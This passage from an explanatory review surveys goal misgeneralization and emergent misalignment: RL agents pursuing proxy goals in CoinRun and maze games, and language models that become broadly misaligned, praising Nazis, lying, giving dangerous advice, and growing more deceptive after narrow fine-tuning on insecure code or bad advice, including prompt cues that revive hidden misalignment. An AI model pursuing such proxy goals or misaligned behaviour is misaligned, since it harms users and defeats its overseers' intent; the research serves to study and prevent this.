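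A two-class example shows how strong this effect can be. If the network favours its chosen class by a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) when it is right and ln(1 + e^m) when it is wrong. If the shortcut fails on 2.5% of images, those images account for about 10% of the total loss at a margin of 1 and 95% at a margin of 5. At the larger margin, the gradient pushes mainly against the shortcut, even though the training set is the same.

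With a low learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and gradually memorise the exceptions. In the experiments, networks did better on the test images if the exceptions had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't rule out other effects of a high learning rate.

Reducing the batch size, the number of examples used at each step, makes the steps noisier, as raising the learning rate does. If the examples are independent, the random part of each step has a typical size proportional to η/√b, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. But a smaller batch doesn't lengthen the average step, so it isn't equivalent to a higher learning rate.

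Barsbey and colleagues compared high learning rates with changes to batch size, momentum, L1 and L2 penalties and two specialised training methods. High learning rates matched or outperformed the alternatives at combining robustness, compressibility and use of the reliable feature. Adding an L1 or L2 penalty sometimes improved the combination further. They found similar effects in a pretrained transformer classifying photographs of faces. Networks trained on ImageNet with higher learning rates also relied less on the background.

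The learning rate can only be raised so far before training becomes unstable or accuracy collapses. In Shah and colleagues' artificial task, changing the training settings did not stop networks from relying on the simple feature. The proposed mechanism also needs training examples on which the shortcut fails. Without them, greater confidence in the shortcut only lowers the loss, and no gradient pushes the network towards the intended rule.

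## When does an agent learn a simpler goal than the one it was rewarded for?

An agent can learn a simpler goal than its designers intended if that goal earns almost as much reward in training. The risk is greatest when training rarely includes situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Experiments with small games show that this happens even when the reward is correct. A theorem gives a condition under which an agent with the wrong goal still counts as well trained, but it doesn't establish whether training is more likely to produce such an agent than one with the intended goal. The best available theory of that bias applies to an idealised learner, not to gradient descent.

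### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. It receives an observation, such as a frame of a game, and chooses an action. Sometimes it then receives a reward, a number that the designers' program calculates. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action for each observation. One play of the game is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, each usually multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay so that earlier rewards count for more.

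Training makes actions more probable if high returns followed them. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, changes the parameters in proportion to

Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, and Rₜ is the discounted reward from that step on. The reward enters only as a number. Nothing in the formula identifies the feature of the game that earned it. If a coin and a wall always appear together, the update is the same whichever of them the designers had in mind.

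### The coin at the end of the level

In 2019 the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett each proposed simple maze games in which an agent might learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built versions of both in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and added another game, CoinRun. Their experiments were the first to demonstrate what they call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

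In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

The researchers then put the coin at random places in new levels. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent's behaviour in the new levels fitted the goal of going to the end.

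When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and they missed it even less as that share grew. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often such an agent would miss it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than that, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

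In one of the maze games, a mouse looks for cheese that is always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere after training, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. Going to the corner was now an imperfect proxy for finding the cheese, and agents that did so lost some reward in training, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

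Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended objective because it depends on simpler features or because it offers more frequent successes to learn from. In their game of keys and chests, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. Collecting keys may be a simpler goal than opening chests, but agents also pick up keys more often than they open chests, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which difference mattered.

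### Which goal did the agent learn?

An agent that runs to the end of the level might be pursuing "go right" or "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested which goal it was pursuing by making the wall at the end permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "go right".

The agent's training method, PPO, trains two parts together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. In levels with a permeable wall, its estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept the agent moving. So the actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin, even though the critic's estimates had guided the actor's training. Someone who examines only one part of such a system can therefore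 mispredict what the other will do.

A failure in a new level could also be plain incompetence. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) p(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) p(d), summed over possible policies d

Here, p_agent is the probability of the system's path if it is pursuing some goal, and p_device is the probability of that path if it is following some arbitrary rule. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid, a policy that always went to the old location of the goal had −log p_agent = 14.1 and −log p_device = 30. Lower values mean higher probability, so the goal explanation was far more probable. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the values were 72 and 69, slightly favouring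 the arbitrary rule. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Following a partner that leads the wrong way

In CoinRun, the agent ends the episode without the coin and has no chance to correct itself. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that continued to pursue a proxy while it was losing points. (Rohin Shah's group at DeepMind is not the one that joined handwritten digits to photographs.)

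One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained points for the correct next sphere and lost points for a wrong one. In training, it often had a scripted partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed that partner too and did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

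The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following a bad partner. The reward had never favoured following one, but nothing in training had required the agent to check whether its partner was good. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, and it lost far less reward than when it skilfully followed the wrong partner.

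Other researchers had built the agent for a different purpose, so this failure was not designed. That matters because Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and that these are therefore weak evidence of how common it is. Their definition also differs from that of Langosco and colleagues. It requires that the system could pursue the intended objective in the new situation, perhaps after a little more training, but not that it represents any goal internally.

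### When does a proxy count as near-optimal?

Two per cent of levels made a large difference in CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a result about why such small shares matter. They treat an environment as a collection of levels and scale returns between 0 and 1. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and a policy's return.

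A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended objective. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy has a regret of more than a threshold C under the intended objective. In the maze, a level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, when the agent is in use. Let ε be the tolerance, meaning that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 states that if

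α ≤ ε

then there is a policy within that tolerance which, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy and falls short of the best intended return by more than βC.

The proof constructs the policy. It pursues the proxy everywhere, so it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. In the distinguishing levels, it can lose at most the full range of returns, which is 1. Therefore

return in training ≥ best return − α ≥ best return − ε

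Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α) and the tolerance is 2% of the maximum return (ε). Out of 1,000 training levels, 10 are distinguishing, so an agent that scores zero on all of them loses at most 10 of a possible 1,000 points, which is within the 20-point tolerance. An encoder could leave out the sixteen-pixel ball for the same reason. If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and the agent loses more than half a point in each, its average return there is more than 0.45 below the best possible.

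The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not that training is more likely to produce it than the other policies within the tolerance. Those include one that always finds the cheese, and one that finds it in the corner but stands still whenever the cheese is anywhere else. Designers don't choose ε, which represents how far a finite amount of training stops short of the best policy, so they can't simply look up its value and compare it with α.

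Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and also testing 0% and 100%. The standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. In a game with the cheese usually in the top left corner, agents trained this way pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. The same was true in a version of keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough for agents to learn the intended goal, even though the researchers had included the dish's position in the observation six times to encourage agents to rely on it. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish, so they had not simply lost their skills.

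The required share varied about tenfold between simple games, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Training agents for much longer made them slightly more robust in the game with the dish.

Situations that distinguish the intended goal from a simpler one can also be rare within a level. In a gridworld built by Shah and colleagues, agents collect apples for points, avoid monsters, and can pick up shields for protection. Shields are useless once the monsters are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in 200-step episodes they kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

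### The trade-off between regret and complexity

To explain why training might prefer the proxy, a theory has to compare policies that all do fairly well. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning for this purpose. They replace gradient descent with an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings w instead of holding just one. After n trajectories, each a record of one episode, its belief in w is proportional to

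exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w)

where Gₙ(w) is the estimated regret and φ(w) is the belief it started with. Settings with high regret lose weight exponentially as n grows.

The weight of a whole region of settings also depends on its size. Settings whose regret is within about 1/n of a region's best keep most of their weight. Their volume shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) introduced earlier as a measure of complexity. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

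free energy ≈ n × (regret) + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Free energy combines a penalty for regret, which grows with every trajectory, and a penalty for complexity, which grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trajectories.

Compare a simple policy with a more complex one that has less regret. Let δG be the extra regret of the simple policy and δλ the extra LLC of the complex one. The two have equal free energy at n*, where

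n* / log n* = δλ / δG

With δλ = 10 and δG = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. The table shows the two costs below and above n*, using natural logarithms.

| Trajectories | Extra cost of the simple policy (n δG) | Extra cost of the complex policy (δλ log n) | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Simple |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 115 | Complex |

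At 1,000 trajectories, the simple policy's region has more than 10^25 times the weight of the other region. The idealised learner can therefore very strongly favour a policy with more regret, then switch to the other policy as data accumulate. The threshold for image classifiers works the same way, except that the more complex model there needs a fixed number of extra bits.

If the proxy loses one point in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, δG equals α, the share of distinguishing levels, so a share of 1% gives the 0.01 in the example. If the share falls to 0.1% and δλ stays at 10, n* rises to about 117,000. If there are no distinguishing levels, δG is zero and the simpler policy keeps the lower free energy however long training lasts. Theorem 1 allows an agent to pursue a proxy in such cases, and the free energy gives a reason why it might, provided that the proxy's policy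 has the lower LLC.

### A mouse that first learns to go to the corner

Elliott and colleagues tested this explanation in a simplified version of the game with cheese in the corner. The mouse moves on an open grid of 11 by 11 cells, with walls only around the edge. It earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, discounted for delay. The mouse and cheese can be placed in 14,520 ways, few enough for the researchers to calculate the exact regret of any policy.

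In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random place in the other 60%, so distinguishing levels were common, unlike in the theorem's most worrying case. Nearly every agent eventually learned to find the cheese, and the researchers studied what the agents learned along the way.

The agents were convolutional networks trained with REINFORCE. Their behaviour stayed roughly the same for long periods and then changed quickly. Elliott and colleagues identified three main phases by measuring how close each policy was to a set of reference policies. They estimated the LLC at several points in each phase for 25 agents with different random seeds.

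| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each phase change, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply. The researchers call the two curves "opposing staircases". The agents went from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, as the theory predicts. Stopping training during the second phase would have produced a capable agent that went to the corner.

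The LLC changed in steps while the overall size of the weights rose steadily, so the LLC was not just tracking a quantity that changes throughout training. The ratio between the change in LLC and the change in regret differed between the two transitions, so the LLC did not simply rise in proportion as regret fell. During the third phase, the LLC drifted down while behaviour stayed almost the same, which suggests that the model was coming to represent the same policy more simply.

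In a wider set of runs, Elliott and colleagues varied the share of episodes with random cheese positions from 40% to 70% and the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99. Agents took longer to reach the second phase when the discount factor was higher. At 0.99, with random positions in 60% or 70% of episodes, they went directly from the first phase to the third. So agents don't always learn a simpler proxy on the way to the intended objective.

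The LLC might help developers detect a change of goal that doesn't affect an agent's score. The researchers also estimated it using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where agents in the second and third phases perform equally well, with zero regret. The estimate still often jumped or changed direction when the agent moved from one phase to the other, so the network had changed in a way that its score in those episodes did not show. These estimates varied much more than the main ones, both within an agent's training and between agents, so they are not yet a reliable warning.

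### From the idealised learner to gradient descent

The main assumption behind the free-energy formula is that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. This holds if the environment contains no chance events and the network can represent an optimal policy, as in the grid. It can fail in a game of luck, where a poor player sometimes scores higher than the best player's average.

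The formula needs an extra assumption to cover a policy that pursues a proxy. It compares local minima of the regret, points where no small change to the parameters lowers the regret. The main assumption guarantees that the estimated regret is well behaved at the best policies, but a proxy policy would be at a local minimum that isn't the best. There, the researchers have to assume a limit on how much the estimate varies, and someone would have to verify that limit case by case. The formula also omits smaller terms, including the effect of the initial belief φ, which could delay or remove a switch between policies.

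The proofs also assume that the policy is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series can represent it near every point. The network in the experiment uses ReLU, which is not analytic because it has a corner at zero. The experiment therefore tests whether the predictions hold somewhat beyond the theory's assumptions.

The largest gap is between the Bayesian learner and gradient descent, which may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relation between the two an open problem and make only qualitative predictions about training.

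A rough calculation with the researchers' figures shows why the predictions can only be qualitative. A phase 2 agent can reach only cheese that lies between it and the corner, so it misses the cheese in about 71% of the episodes with random positions. Those misses make up about 42% of all episodes and give a regret of roughly 0.37. The difference in mean LLC between phases 2 and 3 is about 200. With these values, the formula places the switch at n* of about 4,600 trajectories, fewer than the 9,600 the agents collected for every update. But the agent whose training the researchers show in detail was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million trajectories. Even if the difference in LLC were ten times as large, the formula would place the switch within the first seven updates.

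So the Bayesian preference can't by itself explain why the corner phase lasted so long, at least if each trajectory counts as one piece of data. Slow learning may be a better explanation, since gradient descent can stay on a plateau even when nothing favors the simpler solution, as it did in the small network with two multiplied weights. The experiment supports the idea that agents learn simple goals before complex ones, but it does not show that they stop at simple goals because those goals have lower free energy.

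### Training on the levels with the most regret

Designers can respond without settling why training finds proxies. If distinguishing levels are too rare to affect the average, a training method can look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose doing this by minimising the worst-case regret:

minimise over policies π: the maximum over level distributions Λ of regret(π; Λ)

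The agent trains in a game against an adversary, which chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere. The designers don't need to know what the proxy is.

Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret is also within ε of the best intended return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. Because the agent can observe which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mix. This bound no longer depends on the share α. With ε = 2%, the agent loses at most 0.02 on average even if every level in deployment is distinguishing.

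An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee in proportion to how far it falls short of maximizing regret. Hidden information can weaken the guarantee more. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy can do well in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Once the agent's worst-case regret has fallen to that unavoidable amount, it has no incentive to improve in levels where its regret is already lower.

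Worst-case reward would work less well than worst-case regret. Some mazes have walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy scores zero in them. An adversary that minimised reward would choose those mazes, and the agent would learn nothing. Regret is also zero in those mazes, so an adversary that maximises regret avoids them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against worst-case reward, the agents did not become competent in any level.

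#### How the methods find rare levels

The researchers tested two existing methods. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the 4,096 with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the altered versions if the agent's regret on them is high. One distinguishing level can therefore lead to many similar ones.

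Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has ever obtained in a given level. For comparison, a shortest-route algorithm also calculated the true best return, which would not be possible in most realistic tasks.

In the game with cheese in the corner, domain randomization failed when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, but both regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese, whichever way regret was estimated. Some versions also worked with smaller shares. ACCEL with the true best return was robust in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001%. The agents trained for the same number of steps under each method, but finding suitable levels took extra computing time. A run in the corner game took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

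#### Where the methods failed

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent was unlikely to obtain a high return by chance. The estimate therefore understated the agent's regret, because the highest return so far was well below the maximum possible. The adversary did not select these levels more often than chance. ACCEL did even worse than prioritized level replay, apparently because it had more freedom to alter levels, which made the faulty estimates more harmful.

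If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, prioritized level replay can't help, because it can only replay levels it has found. ACCEL can't help either unless its changes turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed ACCEL to move the cheese, it succeeded even without distinguishing levels in the training distribution. This is a large advantage, but the designers have to allow the right kind of change. A method that could only move walls would never produce a level that showed the mouse was going to the corner. Even some successful agents failed to reach the cheese in particular positions.

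The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure in the mazes, because a program gives 1 point whenever the mouse reaches the cheese. In a realistic task, the distinguishing levels may be cases that the designers did not think about when they wrote the reward. If the reward is wrong there, the agent's measured regret is wrong too, and the adversary may select those levels because of it. Training would then teach the agent the error more thoroughly than random sampling would.

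Finally, the agent must be able to practise in the rare situations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using simulators and learned world models for this. A learned world model is a lossy compression of the environment. If it leaves out the detail that distinguishes the proxy from the intended objective, as some models of Atari games left out the ball, the adversary can't construct a level in which that detail matters.

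## Do language models learn simpler objectives than their fine-tuning intended?

Language models sometimes learn simpler objectives than their fine-tuning intended. When researchers fine-tune a model on harmful answers in one field, it often starts to give harmful answers in others. In the best-studied case, the broad behaviour fits the training answers better than the narrow behaviour and requires a smaller change to the model. But bad behaviour spreads unevenly, and researchers disagree about the cause. Reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, also rely on simple stand-ins for quality such as length and agreement, partly because of flaws in the ratings.

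### Insecure code and bad advice

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it one task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

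Two control datasets didn't produce the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a course on secure coding. This suggests that the effect depends on both the answer and what it implies about the assistant.

Researchers measure the effect by having another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

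In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, but not with correct advice. They also trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. This made the model broadly misaligned, even though such rewards carry far less information than written answers. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

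Results for other models vary widely. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs on insecure code. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relation between the effect and model size among eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

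Both extreme results call for some caution. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect damage to the model. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of the model unchanged. Control models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in bad behaviour.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow rule

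In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why training produces the broad behaviour when a narrow rule would fit the same data. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

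They first tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When about a twelfth were bad, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a direct penalty on changes outside medicine. Training then minimised

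loss on bad medical advice + c × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from those of the original model, and c sets the weight of the penalty. With a large enough c, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but never gave misaligned answers to the general ones. The network can therefore represent the narrow rule. A model trained with a smaller c could look equally narrow, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters, which showed that the penalty had only hidden the broad solution.

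The researchers compared narrow and general solutions in three set-ups. The simplest used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations at one layer. The other two used low-rank adapters, which add the product of two small matrices to an existing weight matrix.

To measure efficiency, they scaled the fine-tuned parameters by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each resulting norm, or overall size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's lowest loss.

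To measure stability, they added noise to the fine-tuned parameters x:

x′ = √(1 − a²) x + a y

Here y is random noise at right angles to x, and a sets the amount of noise. At a = 0.6, for example, 80% of x remains. In all three set-ups and at every noise level, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

After the penalty was removed, models that had learned the narrow rule continued training on the bad medical advice. They went back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

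### Why the condition costs extra

The rule "behave badly on medical questions" adds a condition to "behave badly", and that condition takes extra bits in a two-part code. All the training examples were medical, so those bits could not improve the predictions. Similarly, nothing in CoinRun's training levels separated the coin from the end of the level. In the language model, the simpler rule is also broader, because it leaves out the limit on where the behaviour applies.

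"Behave badly" is a short rule only for a model that already represents bad behaviour. A network with random weights would first have to learn what counts as harmful in medicine, finance and politics, which a pretrained model has already learned. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than a narrow solution of the same norm did. This fits the idea that general misalignment uses a concept the model had already learned.

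By this argument, the two solutions should have the same training loss, but the general solution's was lower. One possible reason is that the narrow model sometimes fails to apply its condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that the general model gives each training token a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.74 bits. The narrow model gives 0.7 when it recognises the question as medical, which is 95% of the time, and 0.001 otherwise. Its average probability is higher, at 0.67, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.99 bits, because each of the rare failures adds so much loss. It's unclear how often such failures happen, since language models are good at recognising medical questions. A steering vector can't contain a condition at all, because it adds the same numbers whatever the question is, so it has to rely on later layers to confine its effect to medicine.

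The penalty may also account for some of the difference in loss, because by design it pulls the narrow solution away from the lowest training loss, giving an advantage to a solution trained without it. Abudy and colleagues' experiments also showed that a small norm is not the same as a short description. Stability to noise is closer to the parameter volume discussed earlier. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they have not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise. They also cite a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

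An experiment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether training has to end at the broad solution. The researchers tried different learning-rate schedules and found no solution that was much better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They caution that their schedules may not have reached meaningfully different solutions.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before the broad misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. If the broad rule were easier to learn, one might expect it to appear first, but a model might shift slightly towards general misalignment from the start without giving answers bad enough for the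 grader to detect.

### Characters, overlapping features and lost safety training

Many researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers.

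In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million pretraining documents for text connected with persona features in open models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the causal role of these representations during training. It reports that removing a group of persona directions from a Qwen model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

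This explanation is compatible with simplicity bias, because the character gives the model a simple way to represent the broad rule. It also accounts for the control in which users asked for insecure code for a class. A helpful assistant would write that code, so the training answers are not evidence of a malicious assistant.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't require the broad solution to be better. Networks store features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours. If a feature for bad medical advice and a feature for general harm have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving activations 10 units along the first also moves them 3 units along the second. The researchers found that features linked to data that causes misalignment lie closer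 to harmful features than features linked to other data do. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, substantially more than removing examples at random.

Overlap could explain why Soligo's models returned to the broad solution, since further training on bad advice would strengthen the neighbouring features again. It explains less directly why the broad solution tolerates more noise. Both explanations may be partly right, since a general concept of harm could be easy for a model to use because it overlaps with many specific kinds of harm.

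*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein's results give this some support, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, it became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

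### How broad is the misalignment?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the subject of a question makes a large difference to how harmfully a fine-tuned model answers, though it should matter little if the model had simply learned to behave badly. They took 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how close each one was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models that had not been fine-tuned. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer, so they overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt.

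Li and colleagues also rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. When they instead told the original models to act evil, harm did not consistently fall with distance from the fine-tuning data. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil character that acts the same way everywhere.

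Li and colleagues also challenge a result from Soligo and colleagues, whose models learned similar misalignment directions from different datasets, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues confirmed high similarity between advice datasets, but in one model the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was about −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

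Models with the same misalignment rate can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.2 on their scale. Deception rose on average in every model, including some that otherwise changed little.

Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers about how easily the effect reverses. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

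So "behave badly" only roughly describes the apparent objective. The learned rule extends well beyond the fine-tuning task, but it weakens on less similar tasks and depends on format.

### Changing the prompt or the data

If a model learns the broad rule because nothing in training contradicts it, changing the examples should change what it learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a short instruction to the start of each training conversation. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was removed. After training with an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

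The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed much less broad misalignment when later tested without it, though they still wrote insecure code. An irrelevant instruction didn't help. Tan and colleagues suggest that the right instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour. In terms of description length, the prompt supplies information that would otherwise have to go into the weights.

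But the model may still link the bad behaviour to cues in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with the same "evil assistant" instruction and found that harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could bring the misalignment back. In another experiment, they trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". These models almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did when given the one from training. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the claim.

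Mixing in good examples can have a similar result. When Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

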